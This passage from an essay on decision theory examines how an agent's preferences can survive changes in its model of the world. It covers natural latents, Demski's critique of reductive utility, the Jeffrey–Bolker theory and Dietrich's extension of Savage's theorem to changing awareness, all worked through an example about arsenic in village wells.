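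Arsenic can meet these conditions. Suppose two laboratories would each detect any arsenic in the well, and their reports would otherwise have nothing in common. Any model that explains why the reports agree must contain enough information to determine whether there is arsenic. Nobody has to run the tests, since the theorem concerns what the two agents predict. So a helper with a very different model of chemistry could still identify what Ana wants, even though she will never learn whether she got it.

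Depression meets the condition less well, because a single symptom such as insomnia doesn't reveal whether someone is depressed, although each of two large groups of symptoms might. The happiness of ghosts fails the condition unless two observations would each reveal it. A sceptic can predict everything the believer observes without that variable.

The theorem covers only observations on which the agents agree, but people often change their models because the old ones made bad predictions. De Blanc's agent, for example, expected to cross the corridor in three moves, but it took four. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could still use natural latents for the parts of the world that an old theory predicted correctly, and expect these concepts to survive in later theories.

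### Doing without complete worlds

Another response is to stop attaching utility to complete descriptions of the world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a full physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's utility is a computable function of such worlds. If an agent cared about beauty or consciousness, its utility function would have to compute from the positions of particles whether a world contained any.

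Demski also objects to requiring that utility functions be computable. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can output 10 when it reaches the day you press the button. If you never press it, the program will search forever, because no finite stretch of history shows that you never will. The preference is easy to understand, but no program can compute it as a function of whole histories. It also concerns a fact that nobody could learn by watching if you never press the button.

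He prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, in which the agent attaches desirability directly to propositions and doesn't need complete worlds at all. Suppose you think there is a 0.2 chance that you will never press the button, a 0.4 chance that you will press it on the first day, 0.2 on the second, 0.1 on the third, and so on. Your expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If three days pass without a press, the chance that you ever will falls to 0.1/0.3, or one third, and your expected utility falls to about −3.3. You can calculate this every day without evaluating an infinite history. (You would of course do better to press the button at once.)

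A reviewer commenting under Demski's essay agrees that utility over microscopic physics is a problem but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms her propositions and how observations change their desirability. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions.

The reviewer's complaint about language is the more important one here. Demski's approach lets Ana value safe water without knowing any physics and go on valuing it after she learns some. But Jeffrey's theory leaves out propositions with zero probability, so when the believer becomes certain that there are no ghosts, "the ghosts are happy" drops out of her ranking, and the theory has no rule for what should happen to honesty.

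### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Sometimes a person's model changes because she thinks of something new, not because she discovers a mistake. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's theory to such cases. An agent's list of states or outcomes can be incomplete, as when a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant doesn't think of tsunamis. It can also be too coarse, as when he thinks of tsunamis but not of the directions they might come from.

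Dietrich's agent has a separate Savage-style ranking for each level of awareness. He adapts Savage's postulates so that they also connect these rankings, and proves that the agent then maximises expected utility at every level and revises her probabilities and utilities by three rules:

- The utilities of outcomes that she already had in mind, and still does, can change only in their zero and unit.
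- The probabilities of such events all change in the same proportion.
- Enough probabilities never change at all. These represent objective risks such as coin tosses.

If her awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

Suppose it now occurs to Ana that there might be no water under either village. She had given A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. If she gives the new possibility 0.25, the other two must fall to 0.45 and 0.3, because A must remain one and a half times as probable as B. Under Dietrich's version of Savage's P2, thinking of the new possibility shouldn't affect her choice between funding A and funding B, since both give the same result if there is no water. If the ratio changed, some choices of this kind would change too.

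The rule for utilities is similar. Ana had assigned a utility of 0 to having no water, 0.3 to brackish water and 1 to clean water. When she first hears of arsenic, she may change the utility of having no water to 2 and that of clean water to 12, but brackish water must then be 5, which is still three tenths of the way between them. The rule doesn't determine the utility of poisoned water.

These mild requirements allow odd behaviour. Dietrich describes someone who thinks a war between two countries is likely until he considers who would start it. Each country seems unlikely to attack the other, so he lowers his estimate, although "war" and "one of them attacks" describe the same event. A stricter rule would forbid this by requiring an event to have the same probability however the agent describes it.

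A similar rule applies to utilities. Suppose Ana used to think only of "water", with a utility of 1, and now divides it into clean and poisoned water. On what Dietrich calls the classical view, the old utility must equal a weighted average of the new ones. If she weights clean water at 0.8 and poisoned water at 0.2, their utilities could be 1.5 and −1, since 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. Dietrich doubts that this describes real people. Someone who had never heard of arsenic could hardly have taken it into account when deciding how much she wanted the village to have water.

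If he is right, Ana's old preference was for water, stated in the terms she then had, and not for clean water or an average of clean and poisoned water. She would have to form a new preference when those terms change. The rules give the least guidance when an old concept disappears altogether, because they restrict only what the two levels of awareness have in common.

Ana's beliefs therefore affect her preference in a way that changes of probability don't reveal. She couldn't want water free of arsenic until her model of the world included arsenic. Her beliefs determine which possibilities she can have preferences about, but not how she ranks them. A poisoner could share her whole model of the groundwater, including all its probabilities, and prefer that the water contain arsenic.
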